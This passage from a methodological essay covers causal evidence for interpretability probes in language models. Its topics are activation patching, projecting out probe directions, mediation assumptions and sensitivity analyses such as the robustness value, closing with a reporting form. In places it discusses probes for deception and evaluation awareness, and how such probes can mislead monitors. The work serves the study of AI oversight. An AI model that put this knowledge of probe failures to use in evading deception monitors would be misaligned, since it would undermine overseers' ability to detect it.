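The true sentence about Santiago is a more useful comparison than a false sentence with a different city, because it changes the city without changing the verdict. The false sentence would give the same result whether the city or the verdict mattered. The patch must leave the country unchanged, because otherwise it would bring in "Santiago" and "Chile" together, and the later layers would detect that they match. Even a clear result for the verdict wouldn't prove that the verdict concerns truth, because the heads might only detect that two names often occur together.

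Researchers have run similar experiments with the model's answer as the outcome. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches attention heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different random tokens. If the patch still works, the heads must carry something other than the tokens.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether the activations at a person's name also store that person's family relationships. One prompt said that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. Another gave Daisy, Eve and Fiona the same relationships. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve" and then asked the model about Eve. The model answered as if Alice were Eve's mother and Carol her daughter. If the activations from "Eve" had stored "has mother Daisy", the model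 should have named Daisy as Eve's mother.

So the patch had moved Eve's name into Beth's place in the family tree. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in every model and type of relation they tested, provided the model could do the task. Measuring the output of a probe for "daughter of Alice" instead of the model's answer would show whether the probe's output depends on the name or the place in the tree.

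### Removing the direction a probe reads

To find out whether the model uses what a probe reads, researchers often remove the probe's direction and measure the model's accuracy. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new activations are

$$h' = h - (h^\top \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy to mean that the model relies on the information, and no drop to mean that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the information has been removed from the activations.

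*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested this assumption by training a new probe on the edited activations. The models were small networks, including transformers and Mamba models, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones (parity), combining permutations of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The new probes recovered the original accuracy. On parity, for example, the original probe for Mamba scored 0.987 before the removal, and the new one scored 0.988 after it.

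For example, suppose a network stores the label twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read the label perfectly. The model fails if it uses the first copy and succeeds if it uses the second, but the label is still present either way.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to remove a property more thoroughly. The researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The model then runs without those directions. According to *Decodability is Not Causality*, the original study found that a property's probe accuracy need not correlate with its importance to the task.

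Jiang compared this procedure with removing the same number of random directions. In the table, a drop of 1 means the model's accuracy fell to chance. All the models have four layers, with 128 activations per vector.

| Task and model | Layer | Directions removed | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | Last | 66 on average | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, transformer | Last | 96 on average | 0.97 | 0.04 |
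| Brackets, transformer | First | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, transformer | First | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by less than 5% on parity and permutations, so that test had badly understated how much the models relied on the label. The last row shows that the random control matters, because removing any 100 of the 128 directions greatly reduces accuracy.

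The results for parity and permutations are weaker evidence of use than they look. The probe's label is also the model's answer, and in most of those models the removal was at the last layer. An output layer is usually a linear classifier applied after some rescaling, so if no linear classifier can read the answer, the output layer will almost certainly fail too. The bracket result is better evidence of use because three more layers follow the removal.

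Linear probes can also all fail while the model still has the information. In one Mamba model trained on parity, removing 23 directions left newly trained probes at chance but didn't change the model's accuracy. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), Elazar and colleagues found that probes at later layers could often recover a property removed from an earlier one. Attention, for example, can bring it back from other positions. So if a removal doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may have obtained the information elsewhere.

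*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found no such redundancy. It removed two probe directions for each board square in a transformer trained on Othello moves, and the accuracy of retrained probes fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper treats as chance. Always guessing a square's most common state should usually score above 33%, so the probes' training or scoring may have exaggerated the fall. Even so, the contrast with Jiang's results suggests that retraining probes after removing directions needs to be a routine check.

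A removal can fail by being incomplete or by damaging unrelated information. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scored several methods on both kinds of failure. The repeated projection used in amnesic probing was among the least reliable at nearly every layer. Methods that change a property's value instead of deleting it did better.

### Sparse features that the probe and the answer depend on

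In the experiment on Gemma-2-9B's truth probe, *Decodability is Not Causality* instructed the model to answer falsely and removed features found by a sparse autoencoder. If $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i$ its strength on a given input, the probe's score is roughly

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

The paper ranked features by the size of $w^\top d_i$, the weight the probe gives them, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features, and 12 of the top 100, were on both lists. It then removed sets of 16 features:

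| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Selected by probe weight and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The fourth row changes how the first should be interpreted. A feature with a large weight can contribute nothing to the score because it is rarely active. When the selection took activation strength into account, the features that contributed most to the probe's score also had the largest effect on the answer. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing those 16 features. So most of the apparent gap between what this probe reads and what the model uses comes from ranking features by weight alone.

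It is less clear what the features represent. Removing 16 features that were high on both lists changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so at least 70 of the 86 changes must have been on true statements. If the features only encouraged the model to say "True", removing them should have affected false statements about as often. The features therefore probably carry something related to truth, even if it is only the familiarity of certain word pairs.

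### Reading without use and use without understanding

A model can compute something without using it in its answer. For example, it may infer that a user is a beginner and then give a one-word reply that it would also have given an expert. If a probe can read that inference from the activations, it is reading an internal state, even if removing the state doesn't change the reply. Someone monitoring a model for signs of deception might care about such a state before it affects any output.

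*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that, in an image model trained to count objects, a probe can do well where patching has no effect, and patching can have an effect where a probe does poorly. In the final layers, probes at the objects' positions read the total count with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. The model classifies the image from a separate summary position, so information that reaches the objects' positions too late can't affect the result.

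In the middle layers, probes at the objects' positions read the count poorly. Yet copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though that object appeared in both images. The positions may have stored the count in a form that linear probes couldn't read, or carried an intermediate signal that the model later used to calculate it. With larger numbers of objects, the copied activations often failed to restore the full count, which suggests the information at each position was incomplete.

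A direction can also affect the answer while carrying only a surface feature. In the made-up dataset of test prompts, flipping the layout probe's direction changed every answer. Jiang's experiment with the bracket task is a real example. Nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so the transformer depends on a running count of two kinds of token.

Editing can also work in one model and fail in another whose probes are equally good. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models whose probes identified a task almost perfectly at every layer. Changing a single direction at the chosen layer affected the intended behaviour in Chameleon-7B, but changing one or several directions had no selective effect in BAGEL.

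Replacing one value with another gives more specific evidence than removing it, because the researcher can predict how the model's behaviour should change. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) edited an Othello model's activations until a probe's output was a board with one square changed. It then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the new board. An edit that simply damaged the activations might make the predictions worse, but it would be unlikely to make them legal on a board the model had never received.

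### Patches that create unnatural activations

Patching a single direction can change the answer even when the model never uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, and Jiang describes it as a patch that works through a dormant pathway. Suppose a model has two activations, $(a, b)$. Activation $a$ tracks the concept, but later computations don't use it. Activation $b$ affects the answer, but it is zero on every natural input. The source input has activations $(1, 0)$ and the target input has $(-1, 0)$.

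Now patch only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's value along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the target's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the target:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second activation is now 1, and the answer changes. The patch has only switched on an activation that normally does nothing, but the result makes it look as if the model uses $v$ to represent the concept. Copying both activations would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the answer unchanged. If patching a direction has an effect and patching the whole vector has none, the result is probably an artefact of this kind. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction that changes the output most.

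In a reply published the same year, Wu and colleagues argued that even explanations most people would accept can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. The objection is reasonable, because real features are often spread across many activations, including some that later layers don't use. A direction that includes such activations can still be a sound explanation, but it is misleading if its effect depends on combinations of values that natural inputs don't produce.

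Setting activations to zero creates unnatural states more easily than patching does. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns of this, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching over removal in most situations. Patched values come from a real run, so the component can take them, although they may never occur alongside the other activations in the patched run.

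*Decodability is Not Causality* checked for damage in several ways. After every removal, the model still answered "True" or "False". Removing the features that were high on both lists took away only 5.7% of the activations' overall size and slightly changed the next-token probabilities. These checks can detect a model that has broken down, but the patch in the example above could pass all of them. Comparing the patched values with their range on ordinary inputs would catch it, because the second activation is never 1 on those inputs.

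An edit can also be too small to show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Researchers often rescale activations before fitting a probe so that each varies equally. When the probe's direction is converted back to the original scale, it may give large weights to activations that barely vary, so removing it changes little. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, Jiang found that the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it reduced accuracy by 0.02%, but removing a larger set of probe directions eliminated most of the model's accuracy.

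## The assumptions behind each answer and how far they can fail

A school can randomise which students enter a homework programme, but it can't easily randomise the mediator, which is how much homework they do. Most of the theory of mediation is about the assumptions an estimate needs when nobody can set the mediator. Patching lets a researcher set the mediator in a network, so claims about a network's components need far fewer assumptions than claims about students. Claims about concepts need more assumptions, and anyone who compares a probe with a list of surface features has to assume that the list includes every important one.

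### What mediation estimates assume

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give a standard set of conditions under the name "sequential ignorability". Let $L$ be a student's background, recorded before the programme starts. For all values $a$, $a'$ and $m$, they require

$$\{Y(a',m),\,M(a)\} \perp A \mid L$$

$$Y(a',m) \perp M(a) \mid A=a,\,L$$

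where $\perp$ means "is independent of". The treatment condition, on the first line, means that entering the programme is as good as random among students with the same background. The mediator condition, on the second, means that the amount of homework is also as good as random among students who share a background and are all in the programme, or all outside it.

They also need positivity and consistency. Positivity means students of every background have some chance of being in the programme or outside it, and of doing each amount of homework. Without it, some comparisons have no data. Consistency means a student's score depends on how much homework they do, not on why they do it. It fails if an hour of homework a teacher imposes helps less than an hour a student chooses.

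Under these conditions, ordinary data determine the natural indirect effect. Within each background, it is

$$NIE = \sum_m E[Y \mid A=0, M=m]\,\big(P(M=m \mid A=1) - P(M=m \mid A=0)\big)$$

and averaging over backgrounds gives the overall effect. Suppose 30% of students outside the programme do homework and 60% of those inside it do. If homework goes with a score 10 points higher among students outside the programme, the indirect effect is $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ points. The 10 points come from comparing different students, so if motivated students do more homework and would score better anyway, the estimate is too high.

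A widely used list from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele divides the no-confounding requirement into four conditions. Nothing unmeasured may affect both treatment and outcome, both treatment and mediator, or both mediator and outcome. The treatment also must not affect anything that influences both mediator and outcome. Randomising the treatment ensures the first two conditions but not the last two.

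Imai and colleagues' method can't adjust for a confounder that the treatment affects, even if the confounder is measured, and they call this an important limitation. James Robins's alternative allows the adjustment, but only by assuming that the treatment's direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator.

### What setting inputs and activations secures

In a patching experiment, the researcher chooses both inputs and sets the component to a recorded value, so no hidden trait can influence either. Consistency also holds exactly for activations, because later layers receive a vector of numbers and compute the same result whether the network produced the numbers or the researcher inserted them. Patching produces $Y(x, Z(x'))$ directly, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it from other prompts. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher also has to fix the random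 seed or average over many samples.

The assumptions that remain depend on which quantity the study measures:

| Quantity | What the researcher controls | What the researcher still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional gain | The examples and features each predictor receives | The list of surface features is long enough, and both predictors learn well |
| Concept effect | The prompts | The edit changes the concept and nothing else that the probe reads |
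| Component effect | The input and the component | The patched run resembles states that the network reaches by itself |
| Output effect | The value along the probe's direction | The edit doesn't damage or switch on anything unrelated |
| Training effect | The data and the fitting procedure | The control model differs only in what it learned |

The component effect needs the fewest assumptions. Even if the patched run is unnatural, the measured number is correct for the prompts and patches the researcher used, and only its interpretation is in doubt. But the component effect concerns attention heads or neurons, while people usually want to know about truth or deception.

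### No variation at a fixed input

A researcher who has only recorded activations might try to remove confounding by adjusting for the input. Adjusting for the whole input removes all the confounding. In a deterministic network, a given text produces one activation vector with probability 1 and every other vector with probability 0. The mediator condition then holds automatically, because the activations are constant given the text, and a constant is independent of everything. But positivity fails completely, because no two prompts with the same text have different activations to compare.

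Jones and Kording point out that neural activity in the brain varies even when the stimulus stays the same, and that the correlation between this variation and behaviour could reveal the neurons' causal effect if the recording included every relevant neuron. An artificial network can be recorded completely, but it lacks this natural variation.

A researcher can create variation in the activations by patching them, or can adjust for only part of the text. For example, many prompts have the same layout but different activations, so adjusting only for layout leaves variation to compare. But that variation comes from the rest of the text, and any part of it that also predicts the outcome can confound the comparison.

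### Earlier layers that act along two paths

Suppose someone wants to know how much of an input's effect on a probe passes through one attention head. An earlier layer feeds that head and also reaches the probe directly through the residual stream, so it confounds the relation between the head and the probe's score. This layer also depends on the input, and VanderWeele's assumptions rule out confounders that do. Nearly every layer before the head is such a confounder.

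*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when this makes an effect along chosen paths impossible to determine. An arrow in a causal diagram is "blocked" by holding the value it transmits at its untreated level. The effect along the paths left open cannot be determined if the treatment reaches some variable $W$ along an open path, and $W$ reaches the outcome along both an open path and a blocked one.

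In their example diagram, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. If we block only the arrow from antibiotics to survival, pneumonia has to take the value it would have with AZT along the direct path and the value it would have without AZT along the path through antibiotics. Blocking the arrow from painkillers to survival creates no such conflict, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

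Even unlimited experiments on patients would not settle the question about antibiotics. Suppose, as a simplification, that doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients who have pneumonia, and that untreated pneumonia is always fatal. In one population, half the patients develop pneumonia with or without AZT, and the rest never do. In another, half develop it only with AZT, and the rest only without it. Experiments give identical results in the two populations, because half the patients in each develop pneumonia if everyone takes AZT, and half do if no one takes it.

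If everyone receives AZT, but only patients who would have had pneumonia without AZT receive antibiotics, nobody in the first population dies and half of the second does. To tell the populations apart, an experimenter would have to observe the same patient both with and without AZT.

In a network, a researcher can do this easily by running both inputs and recording the earlier layer each time. The head then receives the earlier layer's value from one run, while the residual stream carries the value from the other run to the probe. This is called path patching. It works because the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can replace one component's contribution to the input of a single later head. The result of Avin and colleagues therefore rules out estimating such effects from recorded activations, or even from experiments that set a whole variable at once, but it doesn't rule out estimating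 them by patching separate arrows. The drawback is the number of arrows. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

Statisticians call a variable in pneumonia's position a "recanting witness". *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) discusses mediation without combining two incompatible worlds. It defines effects through treatments that a future trial could administer, such as separate parts of the original treatment that act along different paths. Prompts that vary the concept and the surface separately follow the same idea.

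### Many edits for one concept

Consistency holds for activations because a vector is completely specific. "Set the concept to true" is not. A researcher can announce an evaluation in many wordings, and each may affect the probe differently. If $\pi_v$ is the share of prompts that receive edit $v$, and $\Delta_v$ is that edit's average effect on the probe's score, the concept effect is

$$\sum_v \pi_v\,\Delta_v$$

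Suppose one wording raises the score by 3.0 and another by 0.5. The concept effect is 1.75 if the researcher uses them equally often and 2.75 if nine prompts in ten use the first wording. Both figures are correct, but they are averages over different mixes of wordings. Across the 36 pairs of wordings for evaluation and ordinary use, the choice of pair was enough to reverse the trend with model size.

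Editing activations has the same problem. To raise a probe's score from −1.2 to 2.1, a researcher can move the activations along the probe's direction or replace them with another prompt's whole vector. These edits produce the same score but different vectors, and later layers may respond to the difference.

In some data, two concepts always change together, as sentiment and topic do in an example from Joshi and colleagues. A method that learns from such data can find the combination but can't separate the two. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can't be told apart by looking at them or weighing them but can be with a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of edit can separate concepts that earlier edits couldn't, so a claim that two concepts can't be distinguished applies only to the edits used.

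### Correlated errors and the parameter rho

When a researcher can't secure an assumption, the next best thing is to calculate how badly it would have to fail. Imai and colleagues do this for linear models of the mediator and the outcome:

$$M = \alpha_2 + \beta_2 A + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y = \alpha_3 + \beta_3 A + \gamma M + \varepsilon_3$$

A hidden variable that affects both $M$ and $Y$ makes the two error terms correlate. Their sensitivity parameter is this correlation, $\rho = \text{Corr}(\varepsilon_2, \varepsilon_3)$, which is zero if the mediator condition holds. If the treatment is random, the indirect effect for a given $\rho$ is

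$$NIE(\rho) = \frac{\beta_2\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left(\tilde\rho - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the outcome and the mediator after removing the treatment's effect, and $\tilde\rho$ is the correlation between the two residuals. All three can be estimated from the data.

In the school example, the programme adds half an hour of homework and each hour adds three points, which gives an indirect effect of 1.5. Suppose $\sigma_1$ is 5 points, $\sigma_2$ is 1 hour and $\tilde\rho$ is 0.6. Then

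| $\rho$ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −1.17 |

The effect is zero when $\rho$ equals $\tilde\rho$ and negative beyond that. We can't determine from the data which row is right. Imai and colleagues prove that, without the mediator condition, any $\rho$ between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well, and that the indirect effect could then be any number.

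Knowledge of the subject can narrow the range. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one treating it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report seemed to reduce tolerance of the Klan by making students care more about public order, with an indirect effect of −0.51. This effect would be zero if $\rho$ were −0.68. A hidden variable that explained equal shares of the remaining variation in concern for public order and tolerance of the Klan would have to explain 68% of each and affect them in opposite directions. The most obvious candidate is conservatism, and Imai and colleagues expect conservative students to care more about public order and tolerate the Klan more. Adjusting for conservatism would therefore make the estimated effect more negative.

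This method has limited use for networks because it covers only hidden variables that precede the treatment. A prompt's topic can be such a variable if the researcher changes only one word of the prompt. The layers between the input and the mediator depend on the treatment, so the method never covers them. Patching separate arrows is the better remedy for those layers.

### The E-value and the robustness value

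Most probing studies need a simpler calculation. They find that a probe's score predicts the label after accounting for some surface features, but a feature they left out might explain the remaining association.

One way to measure this grew out of the debate about smoking. As Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, recount, Cornfield and colleagues argued in 1959 that if something other than smoking caused smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer, it would have to be associated with smoking at least ninefold. Nobody had found such a factor. VanderWeele and Ding built on this in 2017 with the E-value, which for a risk ratio $RR$ above 1 is

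$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

Suppose that among transcripts with the same surface features, 36% of those a probe flags are deceptive, compared with 10% of the others. The risk ratio is 3.6, which gives an E-value of 6.66. An omitted text feature could explain away this result only if its risk ratios with the flag and with deception were both at least 6.66, or if one was smaller and the other larger still.

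For probes with numerical scores, the robustness value of Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, is more convenient. It measures a missing feature by the share of variance it explains. Calculating it for a probe takes three steps:

1. Predict the label from the surface features, using examples that were not in the predictor's training data, and subtract the predictions from the labels.
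2. Do the same for the probe's score.
3. Square the correlation between the two sets of remainders. This is the partial $R^2$ of the score with the label.

Let $f^2 = R^2/(1-R^2)$, using the partial $R^2$. Suppose a missing feature explains a share $r_s$ of the variance left in the score after accounting for the surface features, and a share $r_C$ of the variance left in the label after accounting for the surface features and the score. In a linear regression, adding the feature can reduce the score's coefficient to zero only if

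$$\frac{r_C\,r_s}{1-r_s} \ge f^2$$

Setting both shares equal to the same number and solving for it gives the robustness value:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

If the partial $R^2$ is 0.10, then $f^2 = 0.10/0.90 = 0.111$ and

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{0.0123 + 0.4444} - 0.1111\right) = 0.28$$

A missing text feature that explains 28% of the remaining variance in both the score and the label could therefore account for the whole association. One that explains less than 28% of each could not. If it explains more of one and less of the other, the inequality gives the answer:

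| Share of the label's remaining variance | Share of the score's remaining variance needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 28% | 28% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 69% |

Even a feature that explained all the remaining variance in the label would have to explain 10% of the remaining variance in the score. This percentage always equals the partial $R^2$.

Cinelli and Hazlett designed the method for causal effects, and a probe's score doesn't cause the label. But they note that the underlying formula holds for any linear regression, whether or not the regression has a causal meaning. For a probe, the robustness value concerns only whether the association would survive if the researcher added the missing feature.

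Unlike a t-value, the robustness value doesn't grow just because a study has more data. Cinelli and Hazlett note that a t-value of 200 means an almost perfect association when there are 100 degrees of freedom, but less than 0.5% of the variance explained when there are 10 million. A probing study with a huge dataset can therefore have a tiny p-value and a result that a very weak feature could explain. Sampling error still matters in small studies. For the probe with a partial $R^2$ of 0.10, a feature would have to explain 24% of both remainders to bring the 95% confidence interval down to zero with 1,000 prompts, but only 12% with 100.

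### Naming a class of simple features

A hidden variable strong enough to explain a probe's result always exists, whereas in a survey of people one may not. The probe's score is computed from the text, so some function of the text explains all of the score's variance. If people can work out the label by reading the text, another function of the text explains all of the label's variance. Cinelli and Hazlett's formula covers groups of missing variables and nonlinear ones, so without a restriction, these two functions together would explain away any probe's result. This is another form of the data-processing argument.

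A sensitivity analysis for a probe must therefore define a class of simple features, for example everything that a weighted sum of word and word-pair counts can express. The question is then whether some feature in that class, beyond those already in the baseline, could explain 28% of what remains in both the score and the label. A missing feature outside the class, such as whether a statement matches the facts, is not an objection, because the study is meant to show that the model computes such features.

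Researchers can also test the class in stages, with each baseline containing all the features of the one before. Here are made-up results for two probes:

| Surface features in the baseline | Probe 1: partial $R^2$ | Probe 1: $RV$ | Probe 2: partial $R^2$ | Probe 2: $RV$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus word counts | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
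| The same, plus word pairs | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The two probes end with the same robustness value, but Probe 2 is more convincing. Each addition to the baseline removed a large part of Probe 1's association, so the next one might too. Probe 2's association fell only a little when the baseline gained thousands of features. This trend is only suggestive, since a different kind of feature, such as the source of each prompt, could still remove the rest.

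No robustness value is high enough to establish a conclusion by itself. Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold because a value of 15% might be reassuring if the study controls for the main influences but worthless otherwise.

This warning applies especially to datasets that researchers build, because a text feature in them can match the label perfectly. For example, if the four groups of prompts were of equal size, Devbunova's retrained evaluation-awareness probe would have a robustness value of about 0.92 after adjusting for format. A hidden variable that explained 92% of the variation would be very surprising in a survey, but in this dataset the source of each prompt could explain that much.

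### Comparing with observed features

It is hard to say whether a missing feature could explain 28% of the remaining variance, but it may be easier to say whether that feature could be stronger than one already in the baseline, such as length. Cinelli and Hazlett provide formulas for this comparison and warn against assuming that the missing feature would explain the same shares of variance as the observed one.

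They show the danger with a simulation, which translates directly to probes. Suppose two independent text features affect both the score and the label equally, each has the same strength, and nothing else connects the score to the label:

$$s = F_1 + F_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad C = F_1 + F_2 + \text{noise}$$

The noise terms are independent, and all the components have a variance of 1. If a researcher records only $F_1$, the score's coefficient is 0.5. It should be zero. Here is how strong the shortcut makes $F_2$ appear, compared with its actual strength:

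| | Share of the score | Share of the label | Coefficient after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, using the shares for $F_1$ | 33% | 10% | 0.31 |
| Actual shares for $F_2$ | 50% | 33% | 0 |

A missing feature as strong as $F_1$ explains all of the association in this example, but the shortcut implies that most of the association would remain. One reason for the error is that $F_1$ explains a third of the score's total variance, while $F_2$ explains half of the variance left after $F_1$. The other is that the label's shares are calculated with the score held fixed. Among prompts with the same score, a high $F_1$ tends to come with a low $F_2$, so the two partly cancel and $F_1$ looks weaker than it is. Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas correct for both problems. The robustness value in this example is 0.43, which would look high in a paper.

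The conclusion also depends on which observed variable a hidden one is compared with. Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a study of refugees from Darfur, which found that people injured in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace. The robustness value was 13.9%, and a hidden variable three times as strong as gender would not have reversed the result. In *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett also compared hidden variables with the respondents' home villages, treated as a group. A hidden variable a fifth as strong as the villages would have reversed the result. They consider a hidden variable that strong unlikely, because attackers singled out some villages for more or less violence and the home village explains most of the differences in attitudes towards peace.

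Comparing a missing text feature with a weak one, such as the number of commas, would make almost any probe result look safe. The strongest group of text features in the baseline is a better benchmark. If all the word counts together explain much of the label, a missing group a fifth as strong is quite plausible.

### A sensitivity analysis without a result

Formal sensitivity analysis is uncommon even in fields that have known about it for decades. Cinelli and Hazlett examined 164 quantitative papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017 and found 64 that clearly described a way to identify causal effects without a randomised experiment. Only four of these included a formal sensitivity analysis. Probing papers seem to include one even less often. They typically compare the probe with one or two baselines and don't estimate how much a missing feature could change the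 result.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, come closer than most, although they studied models' answers rather than a probe. They asked models whether a photo showed, for example, a male or a female nurse, and changed only the gender word. To measure each layer's indirect effect, they moved that layer's activations 40% of the way towards their values under the original question. For the sensitivity analysis, they subtracted $\gamma\rho$ from the total effect and $0.5\gamma\rho$ from the indirect effect, where $\gamma$ is a confounder's strength and $\rho$ is a correlation. Their robustness score is the share of confounding scenarios in which the conclusion holds.

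They define this score but report no value for it. A value would be hard to interpret, because including more scenarios with weak confounding raises the share. They also don't explain the factor of 0.5. Since they chose the gender word themselves, it isn't clear what the confounder would be.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated indirect effects without patching, using a single number to summarise each layer. They report that these estimates were close to zero, while patching LLaVA-1.5-7B's language layers gave effects between −0.040 and −0.075. They conclude that the model can represent gender without using it spontaneously. But the two approaches use different mediators. The summary number hardly changed with the gender word, so it couldn't carry the effect, whatever the rest of the layer did. Their main results also include clearly non-zero estimates from one of the methods that didn't use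 patching.

The results for the vision layers are open to a more basic doubt, because a mediator has to respond to the treatment and LLaVA's vision encoder receives only the photo. Changing a word in the question can't change the encoder's activations, so swapping them between the two runs should have no effect. Yet on one dataset, Zhao and colleagues attribute about 35% of the total effect to these layers in the 7-billion-parameter model and about 78% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Something other than mediation probably produced these figures. Comparing the layer's activations under the two questions before patching would have shown whether they differed.

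## What a probing study should report

Readers can check an assumption only if a paper states it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers who make a causal claim should state the conditions under which their evidence would establish it, as econometricians do.

### The disclosure proposal

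Lin and Liu's protocol has five requirements:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, why the authors find each one plausible and what evidence there is for it.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, calculate how its failure would change the result, or say what finding would count against it.
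5. The authors discuss how their conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for studies that fit a probe and then remove what it reads. "Causal locality" means that the relevant representation is in single neurons or a small subspace. "Intervention completeness" means that the intervention removes everything the activations contain about the concept. "Behavioural sufficiency" means that the change in behaviour reflects the concept and not something else.

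These assumptions can fail. Jiang's new probes recovered the original accuracy after a probe's direction was removed, so the removal was incomplete. Behavioural sufficiency fails for the layout probe in the made-up dataset of test prompts, because the probe's direction controls every answer but carries only the layout.

The protocol covers only causal claims. A paper reporting that a probe predicts a label with 95% accuracy makes no causal claim, so it would not have to list any assumptions. But its readers still need to know whether the probe depends on the concept or the wording.

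Barez and colleagues recommend six standards for probing: control tasks, simple probes, a causal test, results by layer, a clear distinction between encoding and causal use, and a check that results hold across random seeds and data splits. The layout probe could meet all six, since none requires a comparison with the text alone.

### What the audit found

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, two of them on probing, to see how often papers disclose their assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed assumptions in part, and four didn't discuss them at all. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the results don't show how common the problem is in the field.

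A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds little evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. The coder in the first, smaller audit searched the main text.

The two coders in the larger audit often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim and only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low figure strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code, but a vague coding rule would also produce disagreement.

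Health research has a similar problem, although it has had formal methods for mediation analysis for much longer. Rizzo, Cashin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies*, examined 50 mediation studies published between 2017 and 2019. Five stated the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion, and seven described a sensitivity analysis.

### A reporting form for probes

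A form with nine lines can cover both associations and causal claims:

| Line | What to write |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | One sentence that names the model, the layer and the kind of text |
| 2. Estimand | The quantity that would settle the claim, such as the conditional gain or the concept effect |
| 3. Surface features | The list that the researcher fixed before looking at any probe scores |
| 4. Raw score | The score on examples that played no part in fitting the probe or choosing the layer |
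| 5. Floor and gain | What the surface features score alone, and what the activations add to them, with 95% intervals |
| 6. Concept effect | How the probe's output changes when the concept changes and the surface doesn't, for each surface separately |
| 7. Intervention | The effect of editing what the probe reads, compared with random edits (only if the claim says that the model uses it) |
| 8. Main assumption | The assumption most likely to overturn the result, and how badly it would have to fail |
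| 9. Claims not supported | The stronger or broader conclusions that a reader might wrongly draw |

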